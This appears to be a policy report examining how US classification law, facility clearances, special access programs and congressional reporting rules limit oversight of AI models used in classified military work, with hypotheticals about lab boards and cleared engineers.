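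The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contains the broadest secrecy rule. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. Data the government has declassified are excluded. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it.

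This law applies even to privately owned information. In 2001 the Energy Department classified privately generated information about SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the law to reach that far.

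A general method for training language models does not concern nuclear weapons, so it falls outside the definition of restricted data. A model trained only on public physics might still produce a workable bomb design when asked, and that design would probably be restricted data. It is unclear whether the model's weights would qualify before anyone asked. If they would, under a broad reading of the definition, a lab could hold restricted data without ever having seen a government secret. A narrower reading would cover only the design the model produces, and the lab's duty would be to block such answers.

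| Route | Could it reach model weights? | Could it reach a training method? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Yes, if the lab made them for an agency or built classified information into them. | Yes, if the lab developed it for an agency or from classified information. |
| Secrecy order | Hardly ever, because a patent application would not normally contain them. | Yes, but only if the lab applies for a patent. |
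| Restricted data | Arguably, if the model can reveal nuclear weapon designs. | Only if the method itself concerns nuclear weapons or material. |

None of these routes allows officials to classify a commercial model just because it is powerful. The government would have to acquire the model or a proprietary interest in it, or Congress would have to pass a new law. Officials can still keep a model from the public by other means, as the Commerce Department did by applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

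### How much does the government overclassify?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often officials misuse secrecy. The most famous inquiry, by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's bipartisan commission, did not produce one, but it concluded in 1997 that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. Harper writes that the commission found the culture of secrecy so entrenched that it urged Congress to allow classification only where there was a demonstrable need. The members' unusual access to the system gives their judgment some weight, but they did not test a random sample of documents, and their findings are nearly 30 years old.

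The often-quoted figure of 50% comes from a House hearing in August 2004. Carol Haave, then the Pentagon official responsible for counterintelligence and security, estimated under questioning that about half of classification decisions went too far. J. William Leonard, then ISOO's director, told the same hearing that the government classified too much. Haave had good reason to know and no obvious reason to exaggerate her own department's failings, but her estimate was an impression. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read was overclassified, though most of it was about one subject.

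Congress tried to get better evidence with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which ordered inspectors general to examine their agencies' classification practices. In 2013, the Justice Department's inspector general reported no sign of widespread misclassification in a small sample of documents, though staff had marked some unclassified information as classified. The Pentagon's inspector general also found some overclassification and many faulty markings that year.

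These reviews are more systematic than Haave's guess, but they may well understate the problem, because inspectors mostly check whether a document follows the agency's own guide. If the guide requires too much secrecy, a needlessly classified document still passes.

ISOO's latest published inspections have a similar weakness. In fiscal year 2024, its staff read 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common problem was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Inspectors also checked for overclassification, but ISOO gave no separate rate for it, so the 34% figure doesn't measure how many documents should have been public. Four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified, so the sample is a poor guide to the Pentagon or the CIA.

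ISOO's findings on classification guides are more worrying because each guide governs many documents. Staff examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found eight deficient. Three either gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. The sample is tiny, and some of the defects were only missing signatures or names.

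Officials acknowledge that overclassification is a problem. ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, told the president in August 2025 that it was a longstanding, systemic issue that harmed public trust and national security. In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force blamed outdated programs for high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force was looking for companies to build a replacement, so it had some reason to stress the old programs' flaws. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that overclassification is common, but it is not enough to estimate a percentage.

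### Mistakes and cover-ups

In 2002, CIA officers videotaped the interrogations of two detainees, including waterboarding sessions. The agency kept the tapes secret, and in November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, who ran its clandestine service, had 92 of them destroyed. According to an internal email written the next day, he thought the anger over destroying the tapes would be nothing compared with the reaction if they became public, which would be "devastating" to the agency. The American Civil Liberties Union later obtained the email through a lawsuit.

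Rodriguez has said he wanted to protect the officers who appeared on the tapes, a legitimate concern that may have been sincere. A federal prosecutor investigated the destruction and brought no charges. The public learned of the destruction only in December 2007, from a newspaper report that led to the Senate's inquiry into CIA detention.

The executive order in force in 2005 already banned classification to prevent embarrassment. But the CIA's interrogation tapes showed officers' faces and methods, so the agency had valid grounds to classify them whatever else it wanted to hide. Mixed motives also make it hard to judge other disputed secrets, such as the accident report in the 1953 Supreme Court case *Reynolds*. Outsiders can rarely establish why an official wanted secrecy unless a candid email is released.

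Most overclassification probably has more ordinary causes. Employees risk their clearance, their job and perhaps prosecution if they mark a document too low, but they are seldom punished for marking it too high. Copying the strictest marking takes less time than working out which paragraphs need it. Secrecy can also make a memo seem more important, and it keeps rival offices from interfering. A lab's staff face the same pressures and also fear that the company could lose its facility clearance over a leak.

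The order allows agencies to punish people who knowingly, willfully or negligently break its classification rules, just as it allows them to punish leakers. Agencies seem almost never to punish people for breaking the classification rules. Leonard said in 2011, after decades in government, that he knew of no agency that had disciplined an official for classifying too much. He had filed a complaint over an email that the NSA had classified and prosecutors had used against Thomas Drake, a former NSA employee, but the complaint led to no sanctions. ISOO's 2024 inspections found an agency whose training left out required material on the purposes for which section 1.7 forbids classification, so some of its staff may not have known about these prohibitions.

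Defenders of the system answer that officials can overclassify by mistake, without meaning to hide wrongdoing. They have to predict, often in a hurry, what an adversary could do with a piece of information, and cautious people will sometimes guess wrong. In support of this defense, the Pentagon inspector general's 2013 review found overclassification, but the inspector general did not believe that it concealed lawbreaking or prevented embarrassment.

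This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every unnecessary classification as proof of bad faith. It is less reassuring about the worst cases, because an inspector reading a sample of documents can spot a wrong marking more easily than the motive behind it. Routine overclassification also helps people hide misconduct, since one more classified file attracts no attention. And classifying a model's failure rate by mistake keeps it from legislators who need it just as much as classifying it deliberately would.

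### Proposed remedies

Harper wants Congress to write the classification rules into law, with a task force under ISOO to define "damage to the national security." She would reward staff whose challenges to classification succeed and fine senior leaders at agencies that habitually overclassify. These measures would directly address the incentive to overclassify, though fines might also tempt a nervous manager to release something dangerous. She also proposes annual public audits and a requirement that agencies spend an amount equal to 10% of their classification costs on declassification.

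Agencies would first have to know what they spend. Their reported spending on security clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed or agencies had counted it differently.

The Pentagon's October 2026 memo on classification ordered a pilot, within 180 days, of ACME, an AI-aided system developed by the Air Force. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported in November that the rollout was under way. Software could catch many of the marking faults that ISOO's inspectors keep finding. It could also apply a flawed classification guide to millions of documents more consistently than people do, so its value depends largely on whether officials fix the guides first. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is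 to become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which might let the Pentagon resume counting them.

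## Can a company's directors and staff see its own classified work?

Most of a company's directors and staff can't see its classified work. Directors are responsible for everything the company does, but that doesn't entitle them to read its classified contracts. Like anyone else, they need a clearance and a need-to-know, and a company can lawfully do secret work while most of its board has neither.

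### How a company gets a facility clearance

The industrial security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations, governs contractors that do classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, enforces it for most of them. A lab gets its facility clearance roughly as follows:

1. A government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the lab. The lab cannot apply for itself, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. Sponsorship can come as early as the bidding stage if bidders need to see secrets.
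2. The government checks that the lab is an American company located in the United States, has a record of lawful conduct, and is not under too much foreign influence.
3. The lab names a senior management official, a facility security officer, and an official who runs a program to detect insider threats. All three posts require a personnel clearance at the level of the facility clearance, though one employee can fill more than one post.
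4. The lab lists everyone else who holds a majority stake or can influence its management or its classified work. These people and the three officials are its "key management personnel." The government decides which of the others need clearances and which ones the lab may formally exclude.
5. The government grants the clearance. It decides separately whether the lab may store secrets on its own premises.

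The senior management official matters most for oversight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, this person must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and cannot delegate accountability for them to a subordinate. In principle, the top manager of a cleared facility should therefore know of every classified program there. But if a lab puts its government work in a subsidiary, that manager may be the subsidiary's head rather than the lab's chief executive.

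To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution and sends the government a copy. Using prescribed wording, the board affirms that the director "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" classified information, and does not hold a position from which they could adversely affect the company's performance of classified contracts. Another version of the resolution excludes a director only from higher levels, so they can, for example, read Secret files but not Top Secret ones.

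The statement about the director's position is awkward because a director's job is to affect what the company does. A strict reading would prevent a board from excluding any director who might vote against a secret contract. The rule does not settle the question, but the statement probably refers to what a director could do alone, in which case having one vote among many would not prevent exclusion.

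A company can also exclude its parent, because the resolution can name organizations as well as people. The parent's directors may then know little more than that their subsidiary does classified work. For a company without foreign owners, the rule sets no minimum number of cleared directors.

### Foreign investors

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has enough power over its management to expose secrets or harm classified work. That power can come from shares, a contract, or influence over who joins the board. The company cannot get a clearance until it has dealt with the foreign power over its management. If that power comes from a loan, for example, the company may have to change or end the loan.

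When the influence comes from ownership, the government usually chooses among five instruments. Corporate Compliance Insights calls the board resolution the least intrusive and the voting trust and proxy agreement the most. It notes that DCSA has broad discretion over what to require.

| Instrument | Typical foreign owner | What the owner still controls | What the owner may know |
|---|---|---|---|
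| Board resolution | It has too few shares to elect a director. | Its votes as a shareholder | What other shareholders know |
| Security control agreement | It has a board seat but does not control the company. | Its votes and its seat | Unclassified business before the board |
| Special security agreement | It effectively owns or controls the company. | A minority of board seats | Unclassified business before the board |
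| Proxy agreement | It effectively owns or controls the company. | A few major decisions, such as a sale or merger | What the proxy holders may lawfully tell it |
| Voting trust | It effectively owns or controls the company. | The same few decisions, but trustees hold legal title to its shares | What the trustees may lawfully tell it |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives two examples of the milder instruments. In the first, a British citizen owns 10% of a company and cannot appoint a director. A board resolution would be enough if it identified the shareholder, certified that he will not get classified information, and committed the board to confirm each year that the arrangement still works. In the second, a Danish corporation owns 25% and can appoint a director. That case would require a security control agreement, which puts at least one cleared American on the board as an outside director.

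A special security agreement typically provides for three outside directors, one or two cleared executives, and one or two uncleared directors who represent the foreign owner. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, three cleared Americans cast the owner's votes and join the board. The owner must still approve a sale of the company's main assets, a pledge of its stock, a merger, a dissolution, or a bankruptcy filing.

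A company can gain access to more secrets when its owner gives up more power. Under a special security agreement, the company may need a finding that its access to Top Secret information serves the national interest. A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't need this finding, so an investor that wants its company to win the most secret contracts may prefer to give up its votes.

Every instrument except the board resolution also requires a government security committee. This permanent board committee consists of the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, along with any cleared executives who are directors. It meets DCSA at least once a year. The new outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be American citizens who live in the United States and have no earlier ties to the company or its foreign owner. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* makes them responsible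 for ensuring that DCSA learns of any known attempt to break the agreement.

A company with a significant foreign investor may therefore have cleared, independent directors while an entirely American-owned one has none. The rule requires these directors to protect secrets and see that the company obeys the law, but not to consider whether a secret project is wise.

### A hypothetical board

Suppose a lab has nine directors. The chief executive chairs the board and is the senior management official. The other directors include the chief technology officer, four American investors and professors, and a Canadian computer scientist. A foreign sovereign wealth fund owns 15% of the lab and has appointed a citizen of its country to the board.

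The fund has a board seat but not control, so DCSA would probably choose a security control agreement. The ninth director is the outside director that the agreement requires. Suppose the government clears her and the two executives for Top Secret information, and lets the board exclude the other six directors. The Pentagon then hires the lab for a Top Secret project to adapt a model for planning military operations.

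| Who | What they would learn | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The project's purpose, methods and problems | Turn down the contract or decline to renew it |
| Chief technology officer | Whatever the technical work requires | Advise the chief executive to stop |
| Outside director | What she needs to oversee security | Object in committee and report violations to DCSA |
| Four excluded Americans | Unclassified costs, revenue and staffing | Vote on the budget and on who runs the lab |
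| Canadian director | The same unclassified facts | Cast the same votes |
| Fund's director | The same, within the agreement's limits | Cast the same votes |

The six excluded directors have a two-thirds majority, so they could fire the chief executive or refuse to pay for a secure building. Either vote might end the project, and they would not know what the project was or whether it was working. If they tried to direct the classified work itself, they would undermine the board's statement that they could not adversely affect it, and the government could then invalidate the lab's facility clearance. While the clearance was invalid, the lab could not win new classified contracts and could continue existing ones only with the customer's consent.

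The excluded directors could still learn a good deal from ordinary management reports. They might notice that government revenue had doubled, that 40 engineers had moved to a locked floor, or that a large share of the lab's computing power was unavailable to other teams. The lab must also brief its key management personnel on the results of a yearly security inspection, so an excluded director might hear about security weaknesses without learning what the classified work involved.

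If even the contract's existence were secret, the accounts might show only a vague category of government income. However detailed they were, the accounts would not show how often the model gave commanders bad advice.

### The duty to monitor

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so their directors are responsible under Delaware law for overseeing them. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore it.

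In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, which was the company's main risk. An AI lab's main risks arguably include what its models do in a war.

Under Delaware law, a shareholder who sues directors for failing in their duty of oversight has to show that they acted in bad faith, which is hard when federal law bars those directors from seeing the classified work. Delaware also lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and committees. An excluded director could probably satisfy the duty by making sure that a cleared colleague oversees the classified work and can warn the board in unclassified terms. A board that excluded nearly all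 its directors from the work and never asked for such warnings would be in a weaker position. Delaware's courts do not appear to have decided how far the duty applies to secrets that directors may not see.

ISI Defense, a commercial firm that publishes guidance for defense contractors, says an outside director's security duty overrides the ordinary duties of a board member when they conflict. This interpretation is not a court ruling, but it is consistent with the general principle that federal law overrides state law.

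### The securities-law exception

Public companies must keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, added by the U.S. Congress' *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*, exempts people who cooperate with an agency on national security from both duties. The agency's head must first issue a specific written directive under the president's authority. The directive must set out the facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing. As enacted, the law also requires agencies to send the House and Senate intelligence committees a yearly summary of their directives.

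In the White House's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006), President George W. Bush assigned the president's role in this process to the director of national intelligence. Talking Biz News, a business journalism site, highlighted a BusinessWeek report that the White House would not say whether any president had ever used the exception. Investors therefore cannot tell whether it is used in practice.

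The statutory exception covers only books and accounting controls, although the site described it as also freeing companies from their securities-disclosure duties. It does not suspend the separate laws against securities fraud. Inaccurate books could still mislead investors, because companies prepare their financial statements from them. A company does not need the exception to leave a secret project out of its annual report, because a separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule already bars classified information from filings.

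A privately held lab generally has no such accounting duties under the act. Its investors can learn only what their agreements entitle them to, and classification can limit that further.

### Employees and safety researchers

Cleared employees sign a nondisclosure agreement with the United States, so their company cannot waive it. If an employee refuses to sign, the company must deny them access to classified information and report the refusal.

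The company also has to limit clearance requests to the minimum its contracts require, and cannot build up a reserve of cleared employees. A lab therefore can't get its whole safety team cleared in case someone needs its advice later. It has to show that the researchers' access is essential to a classified contract, which is easier if the contract calls for safety testing. For intelligence compartments, special access programs and nuclear secrets, the government itself decides who gets access.

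Foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the AI research workforce, face a stricter rule. The government can give them limited access only in rare cases, when they have unusual skills urgently needed for a contract and no suitable American is readily available. Even then, they cannot see Top Secret or intelligence information. The person who knows most about why a model deceives its users could therefore be legally barred from examining it in classified work, where deception would matter most.

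Labs that do classified work therefore tend to end up with separate cleared teams. Suppose an engineer on such a team finds that a model misreads satellite photographs of vehicles under trees. She can't show the photographs to the uncleared colleagues who trained it. She might reproduce the fault with public images and send those instead, as long as the fault itself isn't classified. If the fault appears only with classified data, the people best able to fix it may never hear of it. The law protects some reports of wrongdoing to inspectors and Congress, but a puzzling test result may not count as wrongdoing.

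A lab could also use ordinary confidentiality to keep its military work from staff who might protest.

### After the model leaves the lab

Even cleared staff may not know what a customer does with their model. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often require zero data retention, which means the company does not keep the user's requests or the model's answers. The company can still block a request as it arrives if the model runs on its own computers, but it cannot investigate a pattern of misuse later.

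On a classified network, the lab may never see users' requests, and a better contract might not be enough to change that. The parties could end zero data retention without declassifying anything, but the lab's staff would still need the government's permission to read what users typed.

An answer from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the strike on the Iranian school suggests that a lab may know little about how its models are used. *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, by Manson and Chang, quotes him as saying "we don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used." The strike came on the first day of the war, when the American command in the region, which was using Claude within Palantir's Maven toolkit, hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

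Amodei also said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because he thought a human had made the final decision. He could have known the military's general procedures without knowing about this strike, but he could not have checked from the company's own records whether anyone had followed them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with military AI, warned in the same report that AI could speed up targeting until human approval became a "rubber stamp." To find out whether that had happened, a lab would need to know how long officers spent on each recommendation and how often they rejected one.

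It is unclear from Amodei's answer why Anthropic lacked access. Classification, the contract, and Palantir's position between the lab and the military could all have contributed. An executive who did know might also be forbidden to say so, although "we don't have access" is a stronger statement than declining to comment.

There is a respectable case for keeping labs from seeing their classified work, but it applies more to live operations than to a record of the model's errors, which a small cleared team could study afterward. Elected governments are responsible for wars, and few people would want a private company to watch battle plans or veto individual strikes. Amodei himself said that policy basically has to stay in the military's hands. A company that stored wartime requests would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

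### How much control remains

Defense contractors have worked with excluded directors and cleared teams for decades, and a lab that does the same keeps some control. The senior management official has to know about the classified work. If that person is the chief executive, they can refuse to renew a contract, withhold a newer model, or insist on safety tests before delivery. If the company has a government security committee, it includes directors who do not depend on management for information about security.

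Engineers who work alongside military users can see failures that remote monitoring would miss. The Intercept found that OpenAI's contract provides for such engineers. The contract's redacted section on system oversight may give the company further rights. A lab also shapes how a model behaves before handing it over. A model trained to refuse a task can still refuse it on a network that the lab cannot see, though an agency may be able to weaken that refusal by retraining the model or changing its instructions.

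Uncleared employees also have some influence. Forethought proposes that AI researchers form a coalition and pledge not to work on certain uses of AI, since their high salaries suggest that employers badly want to keep them. They could make this pledge without seeing classified documents. But they would need a leak, an official disclosure, or the word of a cleared colleague to find out whether their employer had pursued one of those uses.

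These controls are real, but they depend on a few people who are poorly placed to use them. An embedded engineer can report a problem only to cleared colleagues who need to know about it. The chief executive can act on the report, but may have argued for the contract and be counting on its revenue. If the chief executive does nothing, the engineer can't take the details to the excluded directors, who have the power to overrule management.

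This separation also does more harm at labs than at most weapons makers, because a lab may sell versions of one model to intelligence agencies, hospitals and schools. A flaw that its cleared engineers find in classified work may therefore affect other customers, whom the engineers are not free to warn. A shipbuilder with a faulty secret sonar can protect its other customers by not selling it to them.

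## How do special access programs narrow the circle inside government?

Each special access program has its own access list, so a general or a Pentagon auditor with a Top Secret clearance may still be unable to learn about some of the Defense Department's work. Each program also has safeguards beyond those normal for its classification level, which may be only Secret.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) lets officials use a special access program when a law requires it, or when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary protection is not enough. Officials must limit access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary."

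*Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction that puts this policy into practice, requires someone already in the program to nominate each candidate and vouch for their need-to-know. A designated official then decides whether to admit them. The candidate must also have a clearance, accept random polygraph tests, and sign a separate nondisclosure agreement. An outsider who suspects a problem therefore depends on an insider to nominate them for access.

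For some programs, the approving official can consider whether a newcomer could help separate projects work together. The official is not allowed to consider this for a more tightly held group, which the Pentagon calls Strategic Enabler programs. A lab researcher who had fixed the same fault in another secret model could therefore cite that work to argue for access to the first kind of program, but not to a Strategic Enabler program.

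The programs also have their own security rules, which are set out in the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025). Contractors take questions about the procedures to a program security officer, who passes them to one of the Pentagon's special access program central offices, according to DCSA's *Special Access Programs & Templates*.

### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived programs

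Officials may admit that an acknowledged program exists, though its details stay classified. They cannot confirm the existence of an unacknowledged program to anyone who isn't authorized to know about it. Some contractors also have formal cover arrangements that help conceal their part in the work. A waived program is an unacknowledged one for which the secretary of defense has decided that normal reporting to Congress would harm national security.

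| Kind | May officials admit that it exists? | Who in Congress may normally have access? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Yes | Members of the defense committees, and of the intelligence committees if it is an intelligence program |
| Unacknowledged | Only to authorized people | The same members |
| Waived | Only to authorized people | The chair, senior minority member, staff directors and one security manager of each of those committees |

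The Federation of American Scientists says eight legislators may learn of a waived program. That matches the number of chairs and senior minority members on the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in both chambers. The law also includes those of the two defense appropriations subcommittees, so the number could reach 12. This group is different from the Gang of Eight, which is told about covert actions.

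At least some of the reporting on waived programs is probably in writing, though people often describe it as oral. The law requires the secretary to give the committees' leaders the missing information and the reason for the waiver, but it does not specify a form. Under the Pentagon's instruction, budget papers on waived programs go only to the committees' staff directors.

### How a program begins and ends

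Section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* governs what the Pentagon must tell Congress about these programs. Together with the instruction, it produces roughly this sequence:

1. A part of the Pentagon asks for a temporary project to protect some new capability. Within 45 days it must submit a plan that describes the capability in plain language, explains why ordinary classification is not enough, and sets conditions for ending the protection.
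2. A working group of special access officials reviews the plan. If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the project moves toward termination unless it has a waiver.
3. The deputy secretary of defense decides whether to protect something genuinely new. The director of the Pentagon's central office can approve lesser additions.
4. The Pentagon notifies the defense committees, and 30 days must pass before the program starts.

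The 30-day notice requirement informs Congress of a new special access program but does not let it veto the program. The secretary's waiver power covers the contents of certain reports, not the 30-day notice. Under the law's wording, even a waived program should therefore wait 30 days after the committees receive some notice, although the Pentagon may consider it enough to notify the committees' leaders.

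A larger gap comes from how the Pentagon organizes the programs. It groups them under broad "umbrellas," which contain compartments and sub-compartments, and prefers to fit new work into what already exists. The instruction treats every compartment as a separate program but repeats the 30-day wait only for new umbrellas. If officials added an AI model to an existing program, they would have to tell the committees that the program now protected something new, but the instruction sets no waiting period for that.

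Every year the Special Access Program Oversight Committee considers whether each program still needs its extra protection and each waived program still needs its waiver. The deputy secretary chairs the committee. Its members have a broad view of the department's needs, but all of them are senior officials from inside the Pentagon.

To end a program, officials draw up a plan for its contracts, audits and classified material. They must normally give the defense committees 14 days' notice before declassifying any of it. But the Pentagon can also archive a program with its old protections intact, leaving only a few central offices with access. A failed AI experiment could therefore stay sealed, and engineers who wanted to avoid repeating it would need new approval to read about it.

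### The annual reports that lapsed

Section 119 also calls for two annual reports to the defense committees. One justifies each new program and identifies existing programs with a similar technology or mission. The other gives every program's purpose, milestones and past costs, with estimates for the years ahead.

A separate note in the U.S. Code ended the duty to submit both reports after December 31, 2021, although a copy of the Code's *Special access programs* section checked in August 2026 still contains the requirement. The Pentagon may still send the reports, and Congress may have restored the duty in another law. The note does not affect the notices that officials must give before they start or declassify a program.

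The Pentagon also runs some secret projects under "alternative compensatory control measures," a lighter way to restrict access. Congress requires similar annual reports on these projects, and the note does not list those reports among the ones it ended. As written, the rules may now require more routine reporting on these less restricted projects than on special access programs.

The secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence also may not cut off the access to classified programs that the defense committees had when the defense authorization act for 2022 became law, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, a summary of the statute.

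Other agencies can have special access programs too. Several departments report on theirs annually under a separate part of the U.S. Code. In some other parts of the government, officials must notify congressional leaders 30 days before starting a sensitive program, and the Code bars them from spending money on it until they have briefed those leaders.

### Carve-out contracts

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) normally checks how contractors protect secrets, and it oversees about 12,500 cleared facilities, according to its *National Industrial Security Program Oversight*. A carve-out removes a contractor's work on a special access program from DCSA's oversight. Under the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2023), the secretary or deputy secretary of defense must approve the carve-out.

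Under a carve-out, another office must inspect the contractor at least as often and as strictly as the ordinary rule requires, but the part of the Pentagon that manages the program chooses that office. The 2024 instruction makes this exception standard practice by ordering the Pentagon to phase out DCSA's oversight of special access work by July 2029.

If the Pentagon moved the hypothetical lab's military planning model into a carved-out program, DCSA would still inspect the lab's other classified work, but a different office would inspect the floor where engineers worked on the model. The lab's outside director could not see whether there were any security violations to report unless the director was on the program's list.

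The chief executive would also need to be on the list, despite being the senior management official. The Pentagon would have good reason to admit the chief executive, who could otherwise turn down the work.

The lab would lose an inspector who sees many companies and does not answer to the people running the program. An office that knows about only one program might not notice, for example, that the lab's security staff had too little time for it because they also worked on four others. The lab would not lose a safety inspector, since neither DCSA nor its replacement tests whether a model gives good advice.

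The lab could not easily take its concerns to Congress either. Department of Defense policy forbids contractors from giving program material to legislators or their staff without approval from the director of the Pentagon's central office.

Some internal Pentagon checks still apply to special access programs. Cost analysts can study the programs, and the director of operational testing identifies which ones to oversee when the Pentagon is buying a system. Before regional commanders can plan to use a secret capability, lawyers must normally review it in writing, including a weapons review. A lab's model in a secret targeting system should therefore get a legal review, though by lawyers who work for the same department.

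### What happened when people looked inside

The Navy's A-12, a stealth attack plane designed for aircraft carriers, is probably the best-known failure of a special access program. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave Congress a reassuring account of its progress. Within about two months the contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, admitted they would finish late and exceed the contract's ceiling price. Cheney cancelled the plane in January 1991, before any had flown, and the companies fought the government in court for more than two decades.

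A Navy inquiry in 1990 found that the plane's managers had good reason to doubt their own optimistic forecasts. A Pentagon cost analyst with access to the program had predicted a large overrun, but the warning did not change what Cheney told Congress. Secrecy probably made the problem worse, because few people outside the program could check the figures, but it does not explain why people cleared for the program who knew of the trouble failed to stop it. The inquiry put much of the blame on a culture that discouraged bad news, which also exists in unclassified programs.

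Sometimes a program should not have had special access protection. Timber Wind, a project to develop a nuclear-powered rocket, was once an unacknowledged program. The Pentagon's inspector general audited it and concluded in 1992 that officials had not adequately justified the extra secrecy. The inspector general was able to gain access to the program and criticize it, but only after it had been running for years.

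The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can get its staff into special access programs only for specific projects. Pentagon officials approve the access, and they first consult the leaders of the defense committees unless a law already requires the work. Auditors can therefore examine something they have already identified, but they cannot browse the programs to find out which ones are in trouble.

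The Pentagon's search for hidden UFO programs tested whether investigators could gain access to secret programs. Several people had alleged that such programs were hiding recovered alien craft from Congress, which gave the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, a Pentagon unit, broad legal access to investigate. In its 2024 historical report, the office said it had gained access to the programs and companies that witnesses had named and had found no evidence of alien technology. Some of the programs were real but had nothing to do with UFOs. Another, Kona Blue, was only a proposal, which the Department of Homeland Security had rejected.

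The UFO investigation is good evidence that investigators with clear legal authority and specific names to check can gain access to compartments. It is weaker evidence that nothing stays hidden, because the office that investigated is part of the Pentagon and would have reached the same conclusion if its search had missed a program.

### The case for short lists

The Pentagon describes special access capabilities as a way to gain and keep "enduring military advantages." Some of these advantages disappear once an enemy learns of them. If a foreign army discovered which camouflage patterns fooled an American targeting model, it could paint them on its tanks within weeks, and the Pentagon might not know until the model failed in battle.

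One reason to keep the access list short is that each added person raises the chance of a leak. If each person with access independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 9.5% with 100 people and about 86% with 2,000.

The same arithmetic gives less reason to exclude overseers, because adding five of them to the list of 100 raises the risk only to about 10%. Defenders can fairly answer that a spy would gain far more by recruiting a committee's staff director, who may know dozens of programs, than by recruiting an engineer, who usually knows one. This is a good reason to vet overseers carefully and limit the technical detail they receive.

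The Pentagon itself sometimes prefers a longer access list. Its 2024 instruction directs officials to inform commanders about a secret capability once they expect it to be useful within 36 months. The instruction also favors sharing secrets with foreign governments as far as practicable, so an allied officer may have access to a program when most members of Congress do not. The Pentagon will accept more risk of a leak when a longer list helps it fight, and Congress could reasonably ask it to accept a little more for oversight.

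### Are AI labs inside these programs?

No known detail of the 2025 and 2026 agreements shows that any frontier AI lab is in a special access program. The May 2026 agreements cover classified networks, but a lab can put a model on a Top Secret network without joining such a program.

The public evidence is clearer for cloud providers. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports Oracle's statement that its government cloud supports special access program environments. Oracle is describing what its own cloud can host, and its statement does not show whether a frontier model runs there.

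The lack of public evidence about labs proves little, since an unacknowledged program would leave none if its security worked. The Pentagon's general-purpose AI tools are unlikely candidates for special access programs, which limit access to a short list of people. Its GenAI.mil platform had reached more than 1.3 million users by May 2026. A model adapted for one secret weapon or hacking operation would be a much better fit.

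A lab's model could also enter a special access program without the lab's involvement. Another contractor could in principle build a commercial model into a system far more secret than Palantir's Maven. If none of the lab's employees were on the program's access list, nobody at the company would be entitled to know about it.

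## When is Congress told, and which members?

Congress hears about classified work mainly through a few committees, and what they hear depends on how the executive branch categorizes the activity. The rules grew out of scandals in the 1970s. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that intelligence agencies had plotted to kill foreign leaders, opened Americans' mail and spied on domestic political groups, with little supervision from Congress. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977.

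### The duty to inform

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. Agencies do not need the committees' approval to begin an activity.

Members of Congress have access to classified information because of their office and do not need security clearances, although their staff do. The law gives officials no authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. But the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires reporting only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive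 matters," so an official can still argue that a particular detail is too sensitive to share.

Agencies must report in writing on significant planned activities and significant failures. The committees can ask for more information, including the legal basis for an activity, but only if they know enough about the activity to ask.

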